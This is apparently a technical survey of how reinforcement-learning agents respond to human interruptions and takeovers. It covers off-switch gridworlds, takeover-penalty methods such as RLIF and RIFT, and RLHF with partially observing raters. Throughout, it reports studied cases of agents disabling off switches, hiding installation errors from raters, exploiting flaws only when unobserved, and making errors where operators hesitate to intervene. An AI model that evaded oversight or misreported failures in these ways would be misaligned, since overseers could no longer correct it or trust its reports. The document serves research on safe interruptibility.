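*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of whether a learning method gives a robot a reason to avoid being stopped. A simulated robot crosses a grid to reach a goal worth 50 points. It loses a point per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The direct path passes through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the robot in place until the episode ends, and the robot keeps losing points while it is held. A button off the direct path disables the interruption. Pressing it gives the highest reward, but Leike and colleagues wanted a robot that leaves it alone.

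After a million steps of training, A2C had learned to press the button and Rainbow had not. A2C is a policy-gradient method, which makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. Rainbow is a descendant of Q-learning.

Rainbow's result depended on a change that Leike and colleagues made to the code. After an override, the changed code updated the value of the action the robot had executed instead of the one its policy had proposed. Without this change, the log would contain many cases in which the robot was recorded as moving left through the corridor but got nowhere, so the corridor would seem unreliable and pressing the button would seem to fix it.

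Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, found that a robot trained with plain Q-learning can learn to disable the button used to interrupt it. Their simulated robot earned 10 points for each step in a work cell and lost 1 point for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walked around the grid and occasionally pressed the button, which moved the robot away by remote control. If the presses happened during training, the robot learned to disable the button before starting work. It then earned 9,945 points per trial, close to the maximum of 9,967. If the presses began only after training, it never touched the button and earned 5,655.

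This probably doesn't contradict Orseau and Armstrong's proof, which assumes that the robot records an override as its own executed actions. Riedl and Harrison's robot probably recorded the remote control as a change in its environment. Their remedy was to feed the robot simulated sensor readings during the interruption, so that it registered no loss of reward. That is easy in a grid world but would be much harder for a robot arm with cameras. Freezing the policy before anyone interrupts the robot also works, but it prevents the robot from learning from takeovers.

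### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, turned these scattered results into a general account. The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. They add one more part:

P_A(a | π, s)

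In a modified-action Markov decision process, P_A is the probability that the robot executes action *a* in state *s* when its policy is π. If nobody overrides the robot, P_A equals π(a|s). P_A can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who checks how the robot behaves in other states before letting it proceed.

A policy can avoid overrides by leading the robot to states where overrides are less likely, for example by disabling an off switch. It can also avoid triggering an override in the current state through how it acts or how it appears when inspected. Langlois and Everitt worked out which of these behaviours each algorithm favours in the long run, then tested the algorithms on a version of the off-switch gridworld.

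| Algorithm | What it uses to judge an action | Response to overrides | Disabled the off switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best next action | Ignores them | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | A next action drawn from the robot's own policy | Ignores them | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | The next action actually executed | Avoids states where they will come, but ignores them for the current action | Yes |
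| Evolution strategies | Only the total reward of each whole policy | Avoids them in both ways | Yes |

Virtual Sarsa, the repaired Sarsa described above, leaves the switch alone even though it learns on-policy, meaning that it evaluates the policy it is currently following. The table shows that the choice of next action in the target matters more than the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning, which Leike and colleagues used to explain their results. By that test, soft actor-critic, the algorithm on which Pronovost and colleagues built RIFT, should also be unaffected by overrides, since its target uses next actions drawn from the current policy. However, the convergence proofs cover only tables of values, not the neural networks that robots use.

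Policy-gradient methods are the least understood. Langlois and Everitt found that REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, behaved differently from all four algorithms in the table, and they left it for later work. The evidence that policy-gradient methods learn to prevent interruptions therefore comes mainly from A2C's behaviour in one gridworld.

Another experiment shows what avoidance can look like when the supervisor inspects the policy. A robot chooses whether to do a job in simulation or in reality. Doing the job properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 and 3. Before the robot acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation, and if the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the robot to abort, for a reward of −3. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs:

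- Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw everywhere and were caught every time.
- Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody intervened, and exploited the flaw there.
- Evolution strategies chose reality, did the job properly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality.

The choice takes effect only 90% of the time, so the last policy earns 2.7 on average, compared with 1.8 for one that always does the job properly. Langlois and Everitt argue that the worst-scoring algorithms are preferable because they leave the flaw visible. The same holds for a supervised robot, since a policy that ignores overrides keeps making its mistakes where the operator can see and correct them.

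But algorithms that ignore overrides can also ignore malfunctions that the robot should avoid. In another gridworld, a robot can pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which 90% of its actions become random. The two algorithms that disabled the off switch avoided the whisky, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa picked it up. A robot arm that learned as these two did might wear out a joint, because its value estimates would assume that the joint still moved as commanded. Langlois and Everitt propose logging the commanded action when the hardware fails, so that the robot treats the failure as part of the world and learns to avoid it. When the operator steps in, they would log the executed action, so that the robot ignores the takeover.

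The length of the reward window matters too. Many algorithms add up the rewards from several steps before using the value function, and those steps may include actions the policy did not choose. Leike and colleagues used a one-step window for Rainbow. With a three-step window, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky, so a long window would probably also weaken its indifference to the off switch.

Even Q-learning can fail when several robots learn together. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The front car's passenger often takes over to brake, but not when the second car is close behind, for fear of a collision. Braking slows both cars down, so the second car learns to follow too closely. The front car still obeys its passenger, but the passenger is now afraid to brake. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that removing the affected experience from the training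 data solves the problem if the cars can detect interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted episodes can itself introduce a bias, so the choice of which data to remove matters.

### When the takeover is part of the reward

All these results about indifference assume that the reward describes the task and that a takeover leaves it unchanged. RLIF breaks this assumption. For the last step before a takeover, even a Q-learning target becomes

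−1 + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum still ignores what the operator did next, but the target already includes the −1. If the operator stops half of the cup arm's attempts at the shelf, moving there brings an average reward of −0.5, while hovering brings a reward of 0 if the operator ignores it. Off-policy learning therefore doesn't prevent the arm from learning to avoid takeovers. Other methods that make a learner indifferent to takeovers can't help either, because the takeover penalty is RLIF's only reward, and a learner that ignored it would have nothing to learn from.

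Engineers who can program a task reward can instead leave takeovers out of it and use a method that ignores overrides, but they then lose the information that the timing of takeovers gives about mistakes.

### Ending the episode at a stop

Even without a penalty, the way the training code records an emergency stop can bring avoidance back. Episodes in reinforcement learning can end in two ways. In a termination, the task itself is over and nothing more can be earned. In a truncation, the recording stops but the task could have continued, as when a time limit runs out. If the robot moves to state s′ and the operator presses the stop, the learning target for that step is one of these:

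- Termination: −e
- Truncation: −e + γ · V(s′)

Here *e* is 1 if the robot is stopped and 0 otherwise, and V(s′) is the estimated value of continuing from s′. Without a stop, the target is γ · V(s′) either way.

Suppose the operator stops the cup arm 20 steps from a placement worth 1, and there is no takeover penalty (e = 0). At γ = 0.99, V(s′) is 0.82. The target is 0.81 if the stop is recorded as a truncation and 0 if it is recorded as a termination. Recording a termination lowers the target by 0.81, almost as much as an explicit penalty of 1 would.

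This hidden penalty explains the collapse that Pronovost and colleagues saw when they trained a policy on the simulated lunar lander without an explicit takeover penalty. Training should have left the prior policy unchanged. They conclude that early termination alone is enough to make a policy avoid interventions "at all costs".

If a takeover carries no penalty and simply ends the robot's rewards, the robot has a reason to avoid it only when it expects a positive return from carrying on. In the exact RIFT objective with no takeover penalty, a lander that follows its prior policy earns zero in every state, so it loses nothing by being stopped. The collapse therefore required later states to have a positive estimated value. This probably came from the practical version of the algorithm, which approximates the prior policy's action probabilities and tunes its entropy bonus automatically. Leike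 and colleagues note that if shutdown means a return of 0, a robot can gain by preventing it or by causing it, unless the robot expects exactly zero from carrying on. For example, a robot that loses a point at every step and is unlikely to reach its goal would learn to get itself stopped.

Truncation removes this hidden incentive in both directions and is a small change for most training code. It still accounts for real damage, because if the stop came after the cup broke, V(s′) is low. But V(s′) has to be accurate, and if the operator always stops the arm in the same place, the log has no examples of what would have happened next. Truncation also leaves the explicit penalty −e in place, so RLIF and RIFT still give the robot a reason to avoid takeovers.

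### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Imitation learning uses no reward, so a takeover can't lower one. It can still favour behaviour that draws no takeovers, because takeovers decide what goes into the training data. Return to the cup arm whose operator takes over in 5% of careful attempts, 40% of rough ones and none of the hovering ones. Suppose that in each round the arm copies the mix of attempts from the round before. If the log keeps only attempts without a takeover, then after *k* rounds the share of each behaviour is proportional to

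π₀(a) · (1 − φ(a))ᵏ

where π₀ is the prior policy and φ the takeover rate. This is close to RIFT's solution, π₀(a) · exp(−φ(a)/ω), with *k* in the place of 1/ω. Ten rounds of filtered imitation thus have about the same effect as RIFT with ω = 0.1.

The result changes if the log also includes the operator's corrections. For example, the operator might turn every interrupted attempt into a careful placement, which the arm would then copy too.

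| Training | Careful | Rough | Hovering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior policy | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Ten rounds, copying only attempts without a takeover | 74.5% | 0.6% | 24.9% |
| Ten rounds, also copying corrections | 89.8% | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on the takeover penalty alone, run to the end | 0% | 0% | 100% |

When the policy learns from corrections, hovering stays at 10% however long training runs, because the operator neither removes it nor adds to it. Any other fault the operator misses would also persist. Sirius is closest to this case, though the extra weight it puts on corrections should shrink the share of hovering somewhat.

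The difference is larger for a fault that is rare at first. If the arm hovered in only 0.1% of its early attempts, filtered imitation without corrections would need about 120 rounds before hovering became as common as careful placing, and imitation with corrections would leave it at 0.1%. Reinforcement learning only has to try hovering often enough to estimate its value, and it deliberately explores different actions. Imitation does not search for new behaviors, but it can introduce a fault through copying errors and will keep it if no takeover follows.

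Avoiding this search also limits what the robot can achieve, since a pure imitator rarely becomes much better than the people it copies. Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, tried to get some of the benefit of search without the danger. When their simulated robot is somewhere unfamiliar, it asks a human which of two actions is better, and it later shows the human pairs of recorded clips to compare. It learns to predict the preferred action by supervised learning, so it does not test forbidden actions to see whether they are rewarded. This alone would make the robot short-sighted, so the clips gradually get longer to let the human see the later benefits of a move that looked pointless in isolation.

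Longer clips let the robot improve on its teacher's strategy, but they also bring back some of the incentive that reinforcement learning creates, because the policy increasingly optimises for what looks good to the human over many steps. Frye and Feige show that, under certain assumptions, the procedure is a form of value iteration, a standard method for computing optimal policies. In their experiments, a program replaced the human and judged every clip without error, so the robot could not exploit faults that went unnoticed.

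## Faults the operator does not see, and moments when taking over is hard

A human operator takes over only after noticing a fault and deciding that stepping in is worth the trouble. Operators miss some faults and choose not to act on others, so a policy trained on takeovers gets too small a penalty for those faults.

Suppose the cup arm can damage cups in two equally harmful ways. With a loose grip, 5% of cups slip and crack in full view, and the operator notices and takes over in 90% of these cases. With a tight grip, 20% of cups crack on the side facing away from the operator, who notices and takes over in only 10% of these cases. If each takeover gives a reward of −1, the expected penalty per cup is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for the loose grip and 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.02 for the tight grip, so training favours the tight grip. Takeovers fall by more than half, but four times as many cups crack. A visible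 crack is nine times as likely to lead to a takeover as a hidden one, so replacing visible cracks with hidden ones increases reward as long as the hidden cracks are less than nine times as frequent.

More data would not correct this, because the average penalties themselves are wrong. RLIF's performance bound doesn't apply either, since it assumes that the operator objects to an unacceptable action more than half the time.

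Detection rates also differ between tasks when operators rely on an alarm. In *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025), several robots share human operators, and an automatic detector calls for help when an attempt seems to be failing. In one comparison, the detector flagged 98% of failed attempts to pour marbles into a bowl but only 78% of failed attempts to hang up a mug. It was sometimes slow to react to subtle early failures.

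### Feedback from a rater who sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce what human raters prefer. In the theory, the policy has access to the full state, while the rater sees only a sequence of observations, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about what happened and tends to prefer the episode with the higher expected return under that belief.

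Let G(s) be the true return of an episode *s*, and let G_obs(s) be its apparent return, the return the rater expects after seeing the observations. Suppose each state always produces the same observation and the training method treats the rater as having seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, the method learns G_obs, up to a constant, instead of G. The resulting policy maximises the average apparent return, J_obs, rather than the average true return, J.

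The rater can err in either direction:

- Overestimation error: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)
- Underestimation error: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures. Both definitions compare a policy with a reference policy, and neither requires the policy to intend anything. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average E⁺ and its J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows *overjustification* if its average E⁻ and its J are both lower, so it gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

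Their theorem compares a policy that is best by apparent return but not by true return with one that is best by true return but not by apparent return. Relative to the truly best policy, the apparently best one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from an identity that holds for every policy:

J_obs = J + (average E⁺) − (average E⁻)

The apparently best policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so the difference between its two errors, E⁺ − E⁻, must be larger. Either its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification.

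### Hiding a failed installation

The main example in Lang and colleagues is an AI assistant that installs graphics drivers for a reward of 1. It may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers, which adds 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The assistant can also install CUDA with error messages switched off, but a failure hidden this way subtracts a further *r*, because the user would rather know about it.

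The rater sees only the log. After a hidden failure, the log mentions the drivers and nothing else, just as if the assistant had stopped there. Let p_H be the rater's suspicion, the probability they give to a hidden failure when they see such a log. Its apparent return is then 1 − p_H(5 + r), while a log that shows the failure has a return of 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding pays if

1 − p_H(5 + r) > −4, or p_H < 5/(5 + r)

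If *r* is 5, hiding pays whenever the rater's suspicion is below 0.5. If *r* is 0, it pays at any suspicion short of certainty. Take *r* = 5, a suspicion of 0.2 and an installation that works half the time:

| Behaviour | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA with errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA with errors hidden | 1 | 5 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −1 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, even though the policy that shows them is worth 2.5 more. In experiments with a simulated rater, the assistant's behaviour switched at the point the formula predicts.

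A more suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem, called overjustification. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, *r* is 1 and the rater's suspicion is 0.9. The assistant should stop after the drivers, for a return of 1, but this looks like a hidden failure to the rater. Training therefore favours attempting the installation openly, which earns −2.5 on average.

In another of their examples, which is closer to a hovering robot, a successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant turns on detailed logging. If the rater is 90% sure that an empty log means success, and the installation works half the time, the policy that looks best to the rater is to skip the installation.

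### From raters to operators

The theory needs several changes before it applies to takeovers. A rater judges finished episodes, but an operator decides while the robot is moving, and the takeover changes the rest of the episode. The operator's belief therefore has to cover what the robot is about to do as well as what it has done.

RLIF also doesn't infer a return from the operator's choices, because the takeover penalty is itself the reward. It therefore doesn't need each state to produce a fixed observation, which Lang and colleagues require so that training recovers G_obs. With RLIF, an operator who sometimes looks away only lowers the average penalty. The identity behind the theorem still holds if the apparent return is minus the number of takeovers. However, deciding whether an operator overestimates or underestimates the robot then requires a common unit, so the label depends on how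 many takeovers count as equal to one broken cup.

The biggest difference is that a rater always gives an answer, while an operator can see a fault clearly and still do nothing. The policy then receives no penalty, even though the operator has no false belief. To cover this case, the theory also has to describe how the operator decides whether to take over.

### When the operator sees the fault and lets it pass

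In a simple model, the operator takes over only if the harm they expect to prevent outweighs the effort of taking over. Suppose a fault does 3 units of harm, with effort measured on the same scale. The operator stops the fault when taking over requires 1 unit of effort, but tolerates it when taking over requires 4. The policy receives −1 in the first case and 0 in the second for the same error. The formula in Korkmaz and Bıyık's MILE is a smoother version of this rule.

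Doubt about the fault and doubt about the rescue both reduce the harm the operator expects to prevent. If *q* is the operator's confidence that there is a fault, *s* the chance that a takeover would prevent the harm, *h* the harm and *c* the cost, the operator acts when

q · s · h > c

With *h* = 3 and *c* = 1, an operator takes over if certain that there is a fault and that the rescue will work. An operator who is certain of one but only 30% sure of the other does not, because 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, which is less than *c*.

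The model matters for training if *c* and *s* change from moment to moment in ways the robot's behaviour can influence. Research on robot control gives several reasons to expect that they do.

### What makes a takeover costly

A takeover can cause an accident if the operator's hand and the robot's hand are in different positions. In *Hand-in-the-Loop*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a two-armed robot with 21 degrees of freedom in each hand, controlled by an operator wearing motion-capture gloves. If the robot is gripping a drill while the operator's hand is relaxed, a direct switch of control sends the robot's hand a command to relax too. In each trial, an operator established a stable grasp, let the policy run and then took over three times. Direct switching frequently made the robot drop the tool or release the drill's trigger.

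Li, Huang and colleagues then changed the controls so that the robot copies only the movements the operator makes after taking over. This cut the sudden change in hand command by 99.8% when the robot held a bread clip and by about 99% when it held a drill. The grasp was stable in nearly all trials. In a separate task, picking up small parts, failed grasps fell from eight to one over ten trials. Much of the difficulty of taking over thus comes from the interface, and engineers can reduce it. The handover test required three takeovers per trial, so it does not show whether operators would otherwise have held back for fear of dropping the tool.

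Some safeguards against sudden movements delay the takeover. The system in *EgoWild2Dex* (2026) hands over control only after the operator's arm and hand match the robot's frozen command to within fixed tolerances. In *HELP* (2026), where operators control robots through virtual-reality headsets, the robot stays in standby until the headset's data stream has synchronised. The system also has a module that helps operators when commands arrive late or get lost. The safeguards' delays add to the operator's reaction time. A short wait does little harm if the arm is holding a cup still, but it may be too long if the cup is already slipping.

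Contact with a surface or object also makes control harder. *FACTR* (2025) examined robots that follow a second arm, which the operator moves by hand. Without force feedback, the operator can easily move this arm far from the robot's position while the robot is pressing against something. When contact breaks, the controller corrects the whole difference at once, and the robot moves abruptly, often beyond its speed limits. The tests covered continuous remote control, but an operator who takes over while the robot is pushing or lifting something would face the same difficulty.

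Sometimes a takeover comes too late to save the task. Yu and colleagues give the examples of a cup of marbles that tips over and a mug that lands on its side and is difficult to pick up "even for human operators". In their system, the robot moves back to an earlier position while a person restores the scene by hand. Removing this step made the policy improve noticeably less from one round to the next. The possibility of a spill should make an operator more willing to take over beforehand, but once the marbles are on the floor, a takeover can prevent little further harm. The absence of a takeover is therefore no measure of how bad the spill was.

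*Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often takeovers succeeded when a vision-language model, an AI model that processes images and text, supervised simulated robots. In an audit of failed skill attempts, 9 of the 25 that led to a takeover ended in recovery. In the main evaluation, which used a stronger supervisor, 20 of 65 episodes with a takeover succeeded, compared with 19 of 31 in which the supervisor only reworded the instruction. Takeovers generally followed harder failures, so this comparison makes them look less effective than they are. But the handover itself did cause some problems, such as when a robot could not find its target after getting control back. Human operators may do better, but if they also succeeded 9 times in 25, trying to prevent a harm of 3 would be worth only 1.08 to them.

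The robot's behaviour partly determines whether it is holding a tool, pressing on a surface or close to a spill. If operators are less likely to take over at such moments, a policy could reduce takeovers by making its errors then.

### Reading silence correctly

One reply is that the fault lies in how the training method treats operator inaction. If taking over is easy and the operator does nothing, the robot is probably doing well, but if taking over is hard, inaction is much weaker evidence of that. A method that models how the operator decides whether to take over could account for this difference.

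Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, provide a general framework for such methods. They treat any human reaction as a choice from a set of options, each of which stands for something the robot could do. For an off switch, the options are to press it, which means that the robot stays where it is for the remaining time, or to do nothing, which means that it carries on. If the person chooses better options more often, then

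P(off) = exp(β · r(stay)) / [exp(β · r(stay)) + exp(β · r(carry on))]

where *r* is the reward the person has in mind and β is how reliably they choose the better option. Each press is evidence that staying put was better than carrying on, and each silence is evidence of the opposite. The method uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of *r*.

On this reading, if the arm is going to hover until time runs out, staying put and carrying on are the same behaviour, so the formula gives a probability of one half whatever the reward is. The lack of a takeover is therefore no evidence that hovering is good. RLIF, by contrast, would give the hovering arm its highest possible reward.

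The method can account for the burden of a takeover by subtracting it from the value of pressing the switch. Suppose it assigns equal probability to an action being harmless and to the action doing harm of 3, and the operator follows the simple threshold rule. If the burden is 1, the method can infer from the operator's silence that the action is harmless. If the burden is 4, the operator would stay silent either way, so the probability of harm correctly remains at 50%.

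Korkmaz and Bıyık built a working method, MILE, on this idea. An operator must decide whether to take over before seeing the robot's next action, so MILE trains a second neural network to represent what the operator expects the robot to do. It trains this network and the policy together to predict when takeovers happen, and also trains the policy to reproduce what the operator did. In this model, not taking over means that the operator's own action would not have been much better than the one they expected from the robot, which is a weaker conclusion than the robot having acted correctly.

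Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on a real arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each, while the imitation methods they compared it with struggled to improve. They also had ten people supervise the arm. Their model predicted takeovers better than either a rule that always predicts none or a neural network trained to classify takeovers from earlier rounds. The study with people is a stronger test of the model than their simulations, because the simulated operators followed the formula that MILE assumes.

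MILE uses the same cost of taking over throughout a task, so it cannot represent a takeover that is harder while the arm is holding something. Korkmaz and Bıyık chose this cost by hand for each task, and it reflects the scale of the calculations at least as much as human effort. With the settings for the real arm, for example, the formula gives a 24% chance that the operator takes over on a step where doing so gains nothing. They also acknowledge that the model considers only the current state, although people may wait for a recoverable failure before stepping in.

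Even a perfect model of the human can leave the reward undetermined. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so the rater's choices reveal only an average of the two rewards. Lang and colleagues call what remains unknown the *ambiguity* and prove that no amount of feedback can remove it without further assumptions. In four test cases, they tried a training method that used the correct model of the rater. It found the best policy in three, one of them by luck in their view, while standard RLHF found it in none. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives the general condition for success that any two candidate rewards leading to the same feedback must also agree on the return of every episode, apart from differences that don't matter. This condition fails when the operator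 never sees a crack, because the takeover log would be the same whether or not cracks mattered.

### When the model of the operator is wrong

A training method that overestimates how often the operator notices a fault can treat weak evidence as near certainty that the fault is absent. In the earlier example, the operator notices the crack 10% of the time. Suppose the method starts with a 50% probability that the tight grip cracks the cup on every attempt, and five attempts then pass without a takeover. This would happen 59% of the time even if every cup had cracked. If the method uses the correct noticing rate, its probability that the grip causes cracks falls to 37%. If it wrongly assumes that the operator notices 90% of such cracks, that probability falls to about 1 in 100,000.

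In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. A simulated person demonstrated the best available path across a grid with patches of lava, and the robot inferred the reward from that path while assuming a different set of available paths. The median loss was zero for every type of error they tested, so the mistake was often harmless. But the worst type had an average loss of 2.06, about nine times that of the next worst, and a maximum of nearly 25. The most extreme errors occurred when the person's choice was the worst of all the options the robot considered, which led the robot to infer the opposite of the truth, for example that the person liked lava.

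These experiments used demonstrations, but a missed takeover can create the same situation. Suppose the operator is busy with another robot and cannot step in, but the training method assumes that they could have. It treats the operator's inaction as a choice to do nothing rather than stop the robot, and infers that the fault was better than stopping, when in fact it was worse. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options, but here that advice would cause the mistake it is meant to prevent.

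Wrong assumptions about how people choose can matter as much as wrong assumptions about their options. In simulated decision problems, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that a robot inferred the reward far less accurately when it treated a biased person as roughly rational than when it knew about the bias. One simulated person looked only a few steps ahead and took a nearby reward because a better one was further away than that. A model that assumed the person had foresight inferred that the better reward could not be worth much more. Similarly, an operator who looks two seconds ahead may not react to a bad grip that will drop the cup in five seconds, and a method that assumes more foresight would infer that the grip is fine.

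Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of human behaviour. Without those assumptions, small, specially constructed errors in the model can make the reward arbitrarily wrong. Lang and colleagues prove a similar proportional bound for small errors about the rater's beliefs, provided that there is no ambiguity. An approximate model may therefore be good enough for faults that operators stop at least some of the time, but the no-ambiguity condition fails for faults that never lead to a takeover.

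Engineers could try to learn the model of the operator from the same takeover log, but Lang and colleagues point to an earlier result that no method can learn both how a person decides and what they value without further assumptions. The simple cost model shows why. The operator does not take over when a serious fault is hard to stop or when a harmless action is easy to stop, and engineers can tell these cases apart only with information from outside the log, such as an inspection of the cups.

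## Simulation experiments in which policies avoided takeovers

A simulator records whether the car arrived or the spacecraft landed, which a takeover log does not. Researchers can therefore train a policy on takeovers and then score it on the task itself, with nobody able to step in. In several such experiments, the policy learned to avoid takeovers by not doing the task. In others, penalising takeovers worked well. The result depended largely on the operator and on what else was in the training data.

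### A human supervisor in a driving simulator

Li and colleagues used a method they call HACO to train a simulated car with a person at the wheel. The car had to reach a destination past traffic, cones and warning triangles, and the person took over by pressing a paddle beside the steering wheel. Training lasted 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and the person drove for roughly 8,300 of those steps. The policy then drove alone through 50 new scenes. Its test score, the return, was based on progress, speed and arrival, for which it had received no reward in training.

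HACO combines a value function that ranks the person's actions above the policy's with a penalty on the first step of each takeover:

C = 1 − cos(angle between the policy's action and the person's action)

Each action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for accelerating or braking. The penalty is 0 if the car was already braking when the person took over to brake, and 2 if it was accelerating. Li and colleagues then ran ablations, repeat experiments with one part of the method changed or removed.

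| Training | Return | Collisions per trip | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 349 | 0.79 | 83% |
| Constant penalty of 1 per takeover | 23 | 0.42 | 0% |
| No penalty | 85 | 1.07 | 0% |
| Full method, but the person takes over less often | 220 | 0.87 | 40% |

Li and colleagues write that the car trained with the constant penalty did not move from its starting point, though its return of 23 suggests that it crept forward on some trips. It had about half as many collisions as the car trained with the full method, so it would have seemed the better of the two if judged on collisions alone. The car trained with no penalty had learned to provoke takeovers by driving straight for the edge of the road, and nobody was there to take over during the test.

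Li and colleagues suggest that the parked car may be due to late takeovers, which can penalise an action that was already correct. Another possible explanation is that a parked car rarely needs a takeover to correct it. The person was also supposed to step in against "trivial behaviors", which presumably include not moving, but only the first step of a takeover is penalised. If the person drove a parked car all the way to the destination, the policy would receive one penalty, whereas a moving car that needed five short corrections would receive five. Counting the takeovers during that run would help to separate the two explanations.

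The size of the penalty may also have mattered. The constant penalty of 1 is the midpoint of the graded penalty's range, but the graded penalty probably averaged less than 1, since it shrinks when the car and the person agree.

One person supervised each experiment, and Li and colleagues ran the ablations only once because human time was scarce. They ran the full method three times, and its success rate varied by about 4 percentage points. Variation of that size can't explain a fall from 83% to 0%, but a single run could still have failed for an unrelated reason, as reinforcement learning runs sometimes do.

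*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) extended HACO with a further penalty for disturbing the traffic behind the car and repeated the ablations in the same simulator. Under a constant penalty, the car again stayed at its starting point, with a return of 25 and 2% of trips completed. Without a penalty, it again drove toward the boundary, with a return of 82 and the same 2% of trips completed. The full method completed 85%. These figures are so close to HACO's that the second set of ablations adds little evidence to the first. For example, when the person took over less often, the success rate was 0.397 in both papers, whereas separate runs with human supervisors would normally differ by more.

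In the HAIM-DRL experiments, two imitation methods trained on an hour of human driving had few safety violations in the tests. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the cars hardly moving forward. Neither method penalises takeovers, so a car that hardly moves does not by itself prove that a takeover penalty caused the behaviour.

The outcome was less severe when the system had another source of driving skill. Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, added a rule-based driving model of the kind traffic engineers use. Whenever the person takes over, the system compares the person's action with the one the rules recommend and carries out whichever has the higher estimated value. Removing the graded penalty lowered the success rate from 85% to 46%, and removing the pressure to reduce takeovers lowered it to 32%, but neither car was stuck at the start. The rules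 alone complete 31% of trips, so they may have supplied enough examples of ordinary driving to keep the policy moving.

The same paper tested the full version of HACO with other supervisors. The car completed 82% of trips when its supervisors had at least 20 hours of practice in the simulator and 75% when they had less than an hour, so HACO's good result doesn't depend on one skilled person. These tests didn't include a constant penalty, so they don't show whether the car would also have ended up parked under other supervisors with that penalty.

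### RLIF's own benchmarks

RLIF gives every takeover the same penalty, as in the run that produced the parked car, yet Luo and colleagues obtained strong results with it. Their simulated operators were programs of varying skill. In the main condition, the program usually took over when the robot's action was clearly worse than its own, according to a separate value function for the task. In the control condition, it took over at random moments.

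The tasks were turning a pen with a robot hand, walking on two legs and hopping on one. Scores for the pen task are success rates. For walking and hopping, a score of 100 matches a reference expert. The last column gives scores for HG-DAgger, which imitates the operator's corrections.

| Task | Operator's own level | RLIF, value-based takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
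| Turning a pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | about 40 | 108 | 104 | 41 |

The walking result is the best evidence for RLIF's central idea. The operator could barely make the robot walk, but the robot still learned to walk expertly if the takeovers came at the right moments. With random takeovers, it ended up no better than the operator.

The hopping result is harder to explain because random takeovers carry no information about which actions are bad, yet the robot learned to hop almost as well with them as with value-based takeovers. The scores for walking were also close when the operator was excellent, at 107 with random takeovers and 109 with value-based ones.

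A likely reason is that the penalty falls on the robot's own steps, while the initial demonstrations always have a reward of 0, as do most of the operator's steps. Even a randomly timed penalty therefore makes the robot's own behaviour appear worse than the examples from the demonstrations and the operator, and training moves the policy towards those examples. This would explain why random takeovers did well in walking only when the operator was good, since that task began with just 10 demonstrations. Hopping began with 50, and random takeovers scored 75 there even with an operator at level 15. The pen task fits this explanation less well. It also began with 50 demonstrations, but random takeovers scored only 28 to 43, below the 54 that behavioural cloning achieved without takeovers.

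If this explanation is right, these benchmarks are a weak test of whether a takeover penalty alone leads to idle policies.

The operator's judgement affected the results even when the operator steered well. With an excellent walker as operator, the average score fell from 109 to 79 when the value function used for judging came from a very poor policy. The reported spread around the average of 79 was 50 points, so training sometimes worked and sometimes failed badly.

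Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF on a six-by-six grid, where they could calculate the best policy for the takeover reward exactly instead of estimating it with a neural network. The task gave small penalties along one route and larger ones everywhere else. These penalties were hidden from the robot, but the simulated operator used them to judge it. After 20 rounds, the policy followed the intended route from start to goal, although it was trained only on takeovers. The learned values still differed from the true ones but led to the same path. The experiment confirms that takeovers can be enough when the operator objects to every kind of departure from the task.

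### RLIF and RIFT with less demanding operators

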